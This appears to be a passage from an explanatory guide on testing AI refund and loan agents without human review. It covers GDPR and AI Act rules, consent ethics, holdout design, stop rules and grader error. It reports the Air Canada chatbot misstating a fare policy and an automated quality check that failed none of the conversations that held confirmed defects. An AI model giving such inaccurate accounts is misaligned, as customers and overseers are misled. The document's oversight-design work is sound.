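Article 22 clearly covers the refused loan, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender whose staff already approve each decision would struggle to show that removing that approval is necessary for the contract, so it needs the applicant's explicit consent unless national law authorises the decision. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets applicants ask for a human review when a lender has assessed them automatically.

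The €15 refund is less clear. Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision is "similarly significant" if, for example, it has lasting consequences or excludes people from something important, and a decision about €15 will rarely qualify. But a refusal might have legal effects, because a customer who cancels an online order within 14 days of delivery usually has a legal right to the money. The Amsterdam District Court held in 2021 that the ride-hailing company Ola had made decisions of this kind when its software deducted money from drivers' earnings, which affected their contractual rights. A cautious shop could let the agent pay refunds alone and send every refusal to a person, though its holdout would then count wrong payments but not wrong refusals.

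Article 22 may still apply when a company keeps a human reviewer. The guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token check doesn't count. In the SCHUFA case, the court held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A company whose staff approve almost everything the agent proposes may already be making solely automated decisions.

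The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The change would have let a company use the contract exception even where a human could make the decision. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped this change from an early draft. The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks couldn't start until the European Parliament had agreed on its own. As of December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording.

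### Tests on real people under the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 exempts most testing done before a system goes on sale or into use, but not testing in real-world conditions (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's 2026 marked-up copy of the Act). The rules for real-world tests in Articles 60 and 61 apply only if the Act classes the system as high-risk. That category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not a typical refund agent.

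The lender therefore has much more to do than the shop. Under the current text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, it must submit a test plan to a national authority and get approval. Unless national law says otherwise, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the lender must be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. The lender must also protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it is liable under existing law for any damage.

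Article 61 requires freely given consent before anyone takes part. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the company must first tell people the nature and aims of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must also tell them that they can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. *Article 61* adds that the company must document the consent and give each participant a copy.

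| | €15 refund refused | Loan refused |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably doesn't apply, but arguable | Applies |
| Consent to a machine deciding alone | Probably unnecessary | Usually necessary |
| AI Act Articles 60 and 61 | Don't apply | Apply if the agent isn't yet in service |

The last entry in the table matters because Article 60 covers tests before a system goes into service, and an agent in approval mode already handles real applications. The lender could argue that the unsupervised agent is a new system with a different purpose, but the Act doesn't make clear whether that is correct. If Article 60 doesn't apply, the Article 61 consent rules don't either. The lender would then have to meet the Act's ordinary duties for high-risk systems, including effective human oversight, once these take effect.

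The time limit and the reversal rule also fit loans badly. The Chinese lender needed a year to measure the lasting effect of its AI callers, and Article 60 doesn't say whether months spent waiting for repayments count towards the limit. A lender can reverse a refusal by offering the money later, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat or the job the loan was for.

An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended Article 60 to more products, such as medical devices, and did not change Article 61. It also postponed the main duties for credit systems and others on the high-risk list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A private lender's system in service before that date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly.

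Under the AI Act, a lender needs consent to test an agent on 300 applicants, but not to put the same agent into service for everyone. *Recital 141* justifies the consent rule by the possible consequences of testing for individuals. A rollout has the same possible consequences for more people, and until December 2027 the agent may be just as unproven. Article 22 still protects applicants in a rollout.

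### What a company owes for its agent's words

A company can also owe a customer money because of something its agent said. In November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, but the airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow this.

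In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

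The ruling doesn't bind other courts, let alone European ones, but it shows how a holdout could create liability. A shop that removes its reviewers to see how often the agent errs knows that some unchecked answers will be wrong, and a claimant could use the test plan to argue that the shop was careless. The shop would have a better defence if it limited the test to small sums, audited every case and corrected mistakes quickly.

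The shop also shouldn't rely on claims like Moffatt's to count errors. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and kept pursuing the airline after it offered a C$200 coupon. Most people with a smaller loss would probably have given up.

### The dispute over testing without consent

Consent matters most where the law doesn't require it, as is probably true of the €15 refund. Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist, discussed this issue in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), after an outcry over a Facebook experiment. The company had altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether the emotional tone of posts spreads from person to person. Meyer argued that people accept an untested change when a company imposes it on everyone, but object when the company tries it on some users and measures the result. Giving everyone the change exposes more people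 to it and teaches the company less, because nobody is left for comparison.

Suppose a shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month, and its agent errs on 9% of them when working alone and 1% in approval mode. A one-month holdout of 500 requests would cause about 40 extra errors, while a full rollout would cause about 800 every month, and the shop may not notice them.

This argument depends on what the shop would otherwise do. If it was about to remove its reviewers anyway, the test spares most customers from unreviewed answers. If it would have kept them, the test adds 40 errors that nobody would have suffered, mainly to find out whether the shop can save on wages. A drug trial usually offers patients some chance of a better treatment. An agent working alone may answer faster, but the shop has little reason to expect it to be more accurate than the same agent with a reviewer.

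Law professor James Grimmelmann argued in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) that Facebook's study was research on human subjects and needed informed consent and ethical review. On this view, people have a right to decide whether to take on a risk for someone else's benefit, and a company doesn't gain permission to test on them by threatening to do something worse. Clicking through general terms of service doesn't count as informed consent.

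American research rules take a middle position, though they mainly bind federally funded studies. An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, the study couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must inform people afterwards. A €15 refund could count as minimal risk, but the shop would find it harder to show that asking for consent is impracticable when it already has a chat window open with the customer.

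### Whether people dislike experiments or the policies in them

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested the claim about public attitudes. Its 16 studies had 5,873 participants and covered nine areas, such as health care and self-driving cars. In one study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps during a procedure. Some participants read that the director would print the steps on every doctor's badge, and others that the director would put up posters in every treatment room. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to one or the other, then adopt whichever saved more lives. Participants rated how appropriate the plan they read about was on a five-point scale.

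On average, they rated the experiment lower than either policy alone. The same was true in many other scenarios, and the effect was as strong among more educated people and relevant professionals. One reason was that people believed a company or hospital needs consent to impose something on half of a population but not on all of it. This belief resembles the AI Act's treatment of the lender.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied in *The minimum mean paradox* (2019) that averages can produce this result even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose half of a shop's customers rate an agent that decides alone 5 and waiting for staff 3, while the other half give the opposite ratings. Each policy averages 4. If every customer gives an experiment the same rating as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 3. That is lower than either policy's average, although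 no customer rates the experiment below both policies.

The three researchers also ran six studies of their own, published as *Critical Condition* (2020). Participants judged either a company's policy changes or an experiment testing those changes. When participants found all the changes acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found a change unacceptable, they objected less to the experiment than to the change.

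Asking the same person about all three plans separates the two explanations. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did this in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. A substantial share of participants rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less, which the averaging effect can't explain. Some people do seem to object to experiments as such, but comparing averages between separate groups can exaggerate how many.

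Both sets of results come from people judging scenarios. They are useful for predicting complaints, but they can't show what a company owes its customers. A shop should first ask customers whether they would accept an agent that decides refunds with nobody checking. If they wouldn't, they will probably object to the holdout too, however carefully the shop explains the randomization.

### Notice

A customer who knows that an AI is deciding can check the answer or ask for a human. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required suppliers of conversational AI systems, including refund agents, to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

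Telling customers that they're dealing with an AI can change the result a great deal. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a person. The chatbot sold as much as proficient staff when it didn't disclose that it was a chatbot. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, responses among truck drivers fell by only 11%, so a shop can't assume that another study's figure will apply to its own customers.

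In a refund holdout, customers in both groups deal with the same agent, so telling all of them that it is an AI doesn't bias the comparison, but telling only the holdout group that nobody will check the decision might. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) reports two experiments in which 866 people could lie for money. They cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with a person. Customers who know that no human will read their claim may likewise exaggerate the damage to a product.

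Before the draw, the shop could tell all customers that an AI handles refund requests and that staff check most of its decisions, chosen at random. This notice is accurate for both groups. But if the shop would tell customers after a rollout that no human checks the decisions, the holdout could understate how much customers would then cheat. The shop could measure this effect by giving the rollout notice to a random part of the holdout group.

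### Opting out and withdrawing

The right to opt out protects people who have reasons the company can't see, such as a bad experience with a chatbot or an urgent need for the money. It also limits the error estimate to those who stay. Suppose 1,000 customers receive the offer, 600 accept, and the shop randomly sends 300 of them to the agent, which makes errors on 18. That 6% rate applies only to people who accept. Across all 1,000 customers, the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 3.6%, if it would get all of the other 400 right, to 43.6%, if it would get them all wrong.

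When customers can opt out of dealing with the agent, who stays can matter more than how many stay, as with the PSG applicants who chose their interviewer. Cohn and colleagues found that dishonest people preferred to deal with a machine when they had a chance to cheat. If the same happens at a refund desk, an opt-out could remove honest customers and leave the agent with a more difficult group.

Before the random draw, the shop should therefore offer customers the same choice they will have after a rollout.

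Withdrawal damages the estimate more because it happens after people know how the agent treated them. Article 60 lets them demand that the company immediately and permanently delete their personal data. Suppose an agent errs on 80 of 1,000 cases, and 40 of the customers affected then withdraw, along with 20 of the others. That leaves 40 errors in 940 cases, so the measured error rate falls from 8% to 4.3%. A company can reduce this bias by adding each outcome to an anonymous total as soon as it is known, and by publishing how many people withdrew from each group.

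### A person to turn to, and compensation

Letting customers reach a person limits how long a mistake lasts. Article 22 requires this option for the loan, and a shop can offer it for a refund by putting a working "talk to staff" button in the refusal message. Corrected mistakes can disappear from the error count, so the shop needs to record the agent's original error as well as the final result.

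If the button for reaching a human works better during the test than it will after rollout, the results will look better than they should. A shop can't promise a human answer within an hour during a 500-case holdout and then apply the result to a support desk after cutting most of its staff.

Compensation moves the cost of the test from the customer to the company that benefits from it. A customer wrongly refused €15 should get the €15 and something for the delay and trouble. If an audit of 500 cases finds 20 such refusals, paying each customer the €15 plus €10 for the trouble costs €500. The company should pay everyone the audit identifies, since people who don't complain have lost just as much.

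Advertising the extra €10 in advance would invite false complaints, which could raise the measured error rate. The shop can instead promise only to correct any loss, then pay the bonus once it has recorded the outcome. But a later payment can't repair every loss. An applicant who missed a rent deposit because of a wrongly refused loan, for example, may have lost the home.

### Vulnerable customers and outside review

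Children, people in financial distress and people who find a chatbot hard to use may suffer more from the same mistake and be less able to challenge it. Leaving them out protects them during the test, but the results then don't cover them, so the shop must not use those results to justify letting the agent act alone for them later. It can keep the agent in approval mode for these customers instead.

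A shop usually doesn't know which customers are vulnerable, and asking all of them about disabilities would intrude on people who only want €15. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow companies to process such sensitive data, under strict safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect certain harmful biases, but they don't generally permit screening customers for a test. The shop can exclude people whose needs it already has on record and let the agent or the customer trigger a transfer if a problem appears during the chat. Customers transferred after the draw must still be counted in the results.

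An outside reviewer can object to risks that the company has a financial reason to overlook. Article 60 gives this role to a public authority for the loan test, but the shop would have to find its own reviewer, such as a consumer organisation or a paid ethics panel. The review has to happen before the test starts. Utah's medical board complained that it learned of the prescription pilot only after the system was live.

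Reviewers can make the estimate more trustworthy by keeping a dated copy of the plan, so that the company can't change what counts as an error after seeing the results. But if they remove every difficult kind of case, the agent will look better than it is on the full workload, and if they halt the test whenever a bad week alarms them, the error estimates from halted tests will tend to be too high. They should agree on the eligible cases and the grounds for stopping in advance, and the company should report both with the result. Reviewers' approval doesn't replace consent where the law requires it. The ethics panel for the South African study allowed the researchers to withhold some information, but a European lender's panel couldn't waive Article 61.

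### Whose loss makes a case low-stakes

All of these safeguards depend on the cases being low-stakes, and companies tend to measure the stakes by their own losses. Adyen's €2,000 limit caps what a business can lose on one released payment. For a refund, the company's loss and the customer's are often similar. If the shop wrongly pays a €15 refund, it loses €15, and if it wrongly refuses one, the customer loses €15 and some time.

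A wrong loan decision can affect the lender and the customer very differently. Wrongly refusing a marginal applicant cost the South African lender about $32 in estimated profit, but the applicant could have lost a job as a result. A wrong approval can also hurt the customer more than the lender if it leads to debts and calls from collectors.

A stratum should be eligible only if the customer's loss and the company's loss are both small and the company can reverse the mistake before it causes others. By this standard, the €15 refund usually qualifies and the loan refusal usually doesn't, even if the lender could afford thousands of mistakes. The refund doesn't always qualify because the shop knows the size of the order but not the customer's bank balance, and €15 may be someone's food money until payday.

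Small losses can also add up for one customer. If the shop randomizes by customer instead of by request, the agent handles every request from a customer in the holdout. If the agent errs independently on 9% of requests, a customer who makes six requests has a 43% chance of at least one error. The shop can limit the errors each customer is exposed to, for instance by sending all further requests to staff after one confirmed error, while still counting that customer in the agent's group.

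## A worked design for a refund agent

This example uses an invented online shop, with made-up figures and results, to show how the parts of a holdout fit together. The shop receives 100,000 refund requests a month, which its AI agent handles in approval mode. The managers set aside a month to measure how many errors the agent would make alone. They count as an error any payment that the shop's policy doesn't allow, any refusal of money the customer was due, any wrong amount, and any false statement about the customer's rights.

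### Sorting requests before the draw

Before the agent reads a request, the shop's software puts it in one of three strata.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 40,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| Contents | Under $20 | $20 to $100, item sent back | Mostly larger or disputed |
| Undoing a wrong refusal | Pay a day late | Pay a day late | May come too late |
| Time until most errors show | A day or two | Up to two weeks | Sometimes months |
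| Share the agent handles alone | 5% (2,000) | 2% (700) | None |

The shop can correct a wrong refusal in A or B by paying the refund a day late. It can rarely recover a wrong payment, because chasing a customer for $15 costs more than $15, so it relies on these payments being small.

The shop needs to detect errors quickly because it can't stop a failing agent until it sees them. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with merchants and platform workers about customers who use AI to fake photographs of mouldy fruit or cracked shoes. If the customer keeps the goods, the shop may never learn whether the damage was real. B therefore includes only requests in which the customer returns the item. Larger claims that rest on a photograph go into C. In A, the shop lets customers keep the item and accepts that neither the agent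 nor the staff will catch every fake.

C also takes any customer's second request in the same month, and requests from customers whose records show that a wrong refusal could hurt them badly.

The software sorts by recorded facts, such as the price of the item or whether the customer has already contacted the bank. Sorting by judgement is riskier. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the web hosting company Vercel lets code changes go live without human review if a language model labels them low-risk. The model labels 92% of security changes as high-risk, so about 1 in 12 could go live unreviewed. People with a stake in the answer shouldn't do the sorting either. Benjamin Stark writes that engineers at the software company Ona can't classify their own changes as low-risk.

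Customers then see the notice about the agent and can choose a person instead. The software makes one random draw for each customer who stays, and logs the stratum, the assignment probability and the agent's version. It also randomly picks 2,000 requests in A and 700 in B from those that remain in approval mode, so that the shop can compare them with the unsupervised requests.

### Limiting the harm

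If the agent wrongly paid every request in the holdout in full, the shop would lose at most

2,000 × $20 + 700 × $100 = $110,000.

This is the most that wrong payments could cost. At an error rate of a few per cent, the loss would be a few thousand dollars at most.

Wrong refusals need their own limit, because the customer bears the loss. Staff check every refusal within one working day and pay immediately if it was wrong. The agent may also refuse no more than 15 requests a day on its own. It handles about 90 requests a day, so if it refuses a tenth of them, it should rarely reach the limit. The software sends any further refusals that day to a person before the customer sees them, but still counts them as the agent's answers. Even if the agent starts refusing everyone, at most 450 customers can receive a wrong refusal over 30 days, and most of them would get their money a day late.

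Daily caps guard against a fault in the draw. The agent normally handles about 67 requests a day in A and 23 in B, and the software allows no more than 100 and 40. Even if a fault sent it every request, it could wrongly pay at most $6,000 in a day. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes similar caps in a system that lets some AI-written code changes go live without human review. Each recurring type of change has its own daily limit, from 10 to 2,000, and must have a clean 60-day record before it becomes eligible.

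The payment software enforces the agent's permissions, so a customer can't get around them by persuading the agent. The agent can refund only the original card, only once per order, and never more than the price of the item. It can't change an address, open another customer's account or issue a voucher.

Each refund waits an hour before the money leaves. Anyone on the refund team can press an off switch for either stratum, which cancels the waiting refunds and hands open chats back to staff. Nobody reviews individual refunds during that hour, because staff would then be approving refunds again. Meta's system has a similar delay, but reviewers there can use it to reject a change.

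### Deciding when to stop

The managers expect an error rate of about 1% in A. They decide to halt the agent there if it makes 8 errors in its first 200 cases. If its true error rate is 1%, the chance of this is

Σ (k = 8 to 200) C(200, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%, so bad luck will almost never halt a good agent. An agent with a true rate of 9% would reach 8 errors 99.8% of the time. One with a true rate of 4% would do so only 55% of the time, and after three days, when the 200 cases are over, the rule no longer protects anyone.

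A manager who runs an ordinary significance test every morning on all the results so far risks more false alarms than the test's stated rate, which holds only if the test is used once. With a 5% test and ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe this problem at Netflix, which tries new software on a small random share of its users. Developers there kept rerunning tests meant for a single use because they wanted to catch faults early.

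A sequential test allows the shop to check after every case. For A, the shop keeps a score, L, that starts at 1 and changes with each case that graders have checked:

- after an error, L is multiplied by 0.04/0.01 = 4;
- after a correct answer, L is multiplied by 0.96/0.99 ≈ 0.97.

The shop halts the agent when L reaches 100. The 0.01 is the error rate that it will tolerate, and the 0.04 is a rate that it wants to catch quickly. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.96/0.99 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't borrow. That gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100, no matter how long the evening lasts. The general result is Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) presents as a foundation for continuous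 monitoring:

P(L ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 0.01, an agent whose true error rate is 1% or less has at most a 1% chance of being halted, no matter how often the managers check the results.

For B, the shop tolerates an error rate of 3% and wants to catch a rate of 9%, so each error multiplies the score by 3 and each correct answer multiplies it by about 0.94. The table shows how many errors trigger a halt.

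| Graded cases | Errors that halt A | Errors that halt B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 | 6 | 10 |
| 200 | 8 | 15 |
| 700 | 19 | 43 |
| 2,000 | 47 | – |

At 200 cases in A, the limit is still 8 errors, but the test continues for the whole month. An agent with a 9% error rate would reach the limit after about 55 cases on average, and one with a 4% rate after about 200. Slow grading delays the halt. If graders are two days behind, the agent will handle about 130 more requests in A before the shop can act on its earlier errors.

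Some errors are too serious to count this way. The shop halts both strata the first time the agent pays the wrong person or reveals another customer's data. It also halts them if wrong payments pass $5,000 in total, because errors could become much larger without becoming more frequent. Lindon and colleagues similarly note that the average delay before a film starts can stay the same while a few users wait far longer.

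Vercel also set its stop rules before its test. One of them would have ended the experiment if engineers had to reverse more than 5.1% of changes, three times the usual 1.7%. The usual rate apparently covered changes of every kind. Engineers reversed only 0.39% of the low-risk changes that people still reviewed, so the reversal rate for unreviewed changes could have been 13 times as high without triggering the rule.

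### Counting the errors

The agent runs for the month without a halt. Graders find 20 errors in A's 2,000 cases (1%) and 21 in B's 700 (3%). Pooling the cases gives 41 errors in 2,700, or 1.52%, which understates the error rate for the two strata together. B makes up 47% of the requests in A and B but only 26% of the holdout, because the shop sampled it less heavily.

With inverse probability weighting, each case in A counts 20 times and each case in B counts 50 times:

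(20 × 20 + 21 × 50) / 75,000 = 1,450 / 75,000 = 1.93%.

The 95% confidence interval is about 1.3% to 2.6%. B accounts for 87% of the variance, so adding cases there would narrow the interval most. With the same 2,700 cases, the most precise split would put about 1,080 in A and 1,620 in B, reducing the margin of error from 0.63 to 0.50 percentage points. It would also raise the maximum the agent could wrongly pay from $110,000 to about $184,000.

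The managers can't decide from the 1.93% alone whether to remove the reviewers. In the comparison group, where staff approved every answer, graders find 10 errors in A (0.5%) and 7 in B (1%). Suppose each approval takes one minute and staff time costs $25 an hour.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors a month without approval | 200 | 700 |
| Wages saved | $16,700 | $14,600 |
| Wages saved per extra error | $83 | $21 |

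An extra error in A costs the shop or a customer less than $20, plus some trouble. Even if the true gap between the agent and approval mode is at the top of its confidence interval, the shop saves about $40 per extra error, so it lets the agent take over A. The shop keeps approving requests in B because an error there can cost up to $100.

The kinds of error matter as well as the number. If 6 of the 20 errors in A are each the only one of its kind, a standard estimate is that 6 in every 2,000 future cases (0.3%), or 120 of the 40,000 requests a month, will bring a kind of error the shop has never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule that ends testing once an upper limit on this probability falls below a threshold set in advance.

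### Errors that the graders miss

Graders see the request, the order record and the final answer in the same format for every case. They don't know which arm a case came from, since people who expect the agent to do badly will look harder for its mistakes.

They still miss some errors. If they catch 80% and never object to a correct answer, the agent's error rate in A and B is 1.93/0.8, or about 2.4%. The general correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, also allows for false alarms. Let *r* be the share of answers that graders mark as errors, *c* the share of real errors they catch and *d* the share of correct answers they pass. Then

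error rate = (*r* + *d* − 1) / (*c* + *d* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula for automated graders, and it works equally well for human graders. When errors are rare, even a few false alarms change the estimate a great deal. If the graders catch 80% of errors but wrongly flag 1% of correct answers, the estimated error rate is 1.2% instead of 2.4%. If they wrongly flag 2%, the estimate falls just below zero, which means false alarms alone could explain everything they flagged.

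Poor grading also makes the estimate less precise. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance grows with 1/(*c* + *d* − 1)². The shop's margin of error is 0.63 points with perfect graders and 0.79 points with graders who catch 80% of errors and raise no false alarms. It would be about 1.6 points if the graders caught only 40%.

The shop can measure *c* by mixing 100 files with known errors into the graders' work. If the graders catch 80, the true share they catch is probably between 71% and 87%, which puts the agent's error rate between 2.2% and 2.7% before accounting for sampling error. The shop can measure *d* in the same way, using files with known correct answers.

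The assumed 80% may be too high. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) had two people independently check 80 simulated conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One person marked defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, but only 8 were marked by both. Almost all the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. Of the 15 or so real defects that either person found, the second person caught at most 60%.

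The ordering agent's automated grader did far worse. Its quality check failed none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. If a grader marks nothing, the correction can't recover the true rate. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader's language model noted a suspected fault in 125, but the quality check never used those notes. The shop should therefore send some planted errors through the whole process to make sure they reach the stop rule's count as well as the graders' notes.

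### From two strata to the whole desk

Managers who hope to automate the whole desk need an error rate for all 100,000 requests. The holdout covers 75% of them. With the uncorrected 1.93%, the overall rate is

0.75 × 1.93% + 0.25 × θ(C),

where θ(C) is the agent's unknown error rate in C. It could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 1.45% and 26.45%.

If the managers assume that the agent would err on at most 10% of C, the overall error rate is at most 3.95%, or about 4.4% at the top of the confidence interval. The approval log can support this assumption. For example, if staff change 8% of the agent's proposals in C and an audit finds errors in another 2%, at most 10% of the proposals were wrong as written. However, the log can't show how the conversations would have gone without the corrections.

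C covers the next price range but also contains disputes, and the results from A and B don't show how the agent handles those. Error rates of 1% in A and 3% in B are therefore not enough to predict a rate of about 5% in C. The shop can measure C's error rate by testing one new stratum at a time.

The shop starts with 10,000 undisputed requests of $100 to $200 where the customer returns the item. The agent handles 2% of them alone, which limits wrong payments to $40,000, and makes 10 errors in 200 cases (5%). The next month, the shop tests 5,000 disputed requests under $20. The agent handles 4% of these alone, with at most $4,000 at risk, and makes 16 errors in 200 cases (8%).

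| Strata tested so far | Requests covered | Possible error rate for the whole desk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.4% to 60.4% |
| A and B | 75% | 1.45% to 26.45% |
| Adding undisputed $100–$200 | 85% | 1.95% to 16.95% |
| Adding disputed under $20 | 90% | 2.35% to 12.35% |

The untested 10% includes expensive items and customers the shop wants to protect, so it may never be suitable for a holdout. If staff keep handling those requests, the agent's error rate on them doesn't affect the decision. The agent's error rate on the other 90% would be 2.35%/0.9, or about 2.6%.

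Separate results for each new stratum can reveal a high error rate that a combined rate could hide. Meta widened its system from the safest 25% of code changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety stayed stable, but their figures combine all 535,000 changes the system has reviewed. If the newly eligible changes were a tenth of the total and three times as likely as the rest to need reversing, the combined reversal rate would rise by only a fifth.

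### Customers and workload at full scale

The bounds assume that the agent will do as well on 40,000 requests a month in A as it did on 2,000. It may do worse if customers learn to exploit its weaknesses. Suppose someone discovers that the agent accepts a certain kind of fake photograph. During the holdout, each new account that person opens has a 1 in 20 chance of being assigned to the unsupervised agent, whereas after the rollout every account is.

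Some customers of Chinese shopping platforms abused easy refunds. A platform worker told Zhang, He and colleagues that refund claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) without a return were "basically directly approved". Fraudsters used one altered photograph to claim from four shops. Jiang and Cao report in *Alibaba pushes back on excessive ‘refund without return’ requests to protect merchants* that Alibaba's main shopping sites rejected more than 400,000 refund requests a day over two months. According to Dao Insights, the platforms eventually stopped refunding customers without a return after widespread abuse. Such a policy might have looked harmless in a small holdout. Keeping the $20 limit secret would help the shop, and Fortune (2024) reports that retailers don't like to publicize when they let customers keep refunded goods.

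The agent will hand more cases back to staff after the rollout than during the holdout. If it hands back 5% of its cases in A, staff get about 3 a day during the holdout and 67 a day after the rollout, so customers may wait longer for a person. But a rollout can also speed up the work left to people. At Vercel, the average reviewer went from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.

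The shop can measure both effects by varying the agent's share across its 20 delivery regions. It picks 10 regions at random and raises the agent's share of A in them from 5% to 50%, with enough staff to take cases back as quickly as before. If the agent's error rate is 1.8% in these regions and 1% in the others, the extra 0.8 points are probably due to customers' behaviour. The shop can then measure the effect of workload by cutting staff in a random half of the 50% regions. With only 20 regions, the estimates will be rough, and a tip on a national forum will reach customers in all of them.

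### A comparison group that stays

After the agent takes over the requests in A, the shop still sends a random 2% of them, 800 a month, to staff for approval. Graders check these and 800 of the agent's cases.

Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 2.5% in December. If the rate in approval mode rises from 0.5% to 2% that month, the holiday requests are probably harder for everyone, and bringing back the reviewers would not undo the rise. If approval mode stays at 0.5%, something has gone wrong with the agent, and the shop should bring back the reviewers. An audit of the agent's cases alone would show the same rise in both situations.

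With groups of 800, the shop can detect only large changes within a month. Detecting smaller changes takes several months of data. The group handled by staff also can't show how customers would behave if the agent had never taken over, because its members read the same forums as everyone else. But it lets the shop compare each new version of the agent with current results from staff, and it keeps some staff in practice in case they need to take the work back.

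### Code changes that no person reviewed

Several software companies have published results from letting AI approve low-risk code changes, which resemble small refunds because engineers can usually reverse them quickly. None of them chose at random which changes would skip human review.

At Vercel, 671 low-risk changes went live without human review, and engineers reversed none of them. They reversed 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that were reviewed. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference. The result is encouraging, and it rules out a reversal rate much above half a per cent for the unreviewed changes. But engineers could ask for a review whenever they wanted one, and they may have done so when they were unsure of their work, which would have left the easier changes unreviewed. The reversal rate also leaves out any faults that nobody noticed.

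*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer service software company Intercom, describes a pilot in which AI approved just over 100 code changes and engineers reversed none. By the rule of three, the true reversal rate could still be up to about 3%. Intercom also reports that engineers reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to its back-end code and 5.39% of human-written ones. But AI agents are now involved in more than 93% of Intercom's changes, so the ones people still write themselves may be unusually difficult.

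Meta's system has put more than 331,000 changes live. Engineers reverse the changes it reviews a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes cause serious incidents a fiftieth as often. Since Meta built the system to select safe changes, much of this difference would probably exist even if its review had caught nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of random assignment could affect their results.

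A random draw would fix the comparison, but detecting rare faults takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reversals from 0.4% to 1%, a company needs about 3,000 low-risk changes with human review and 3,000 without. That is about five times as many as Vercel had. Meta's system has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could fill the group without human review almost immediately. It could fill the other group in a month by sending a random 100 eligible changes a day to human reviewers.
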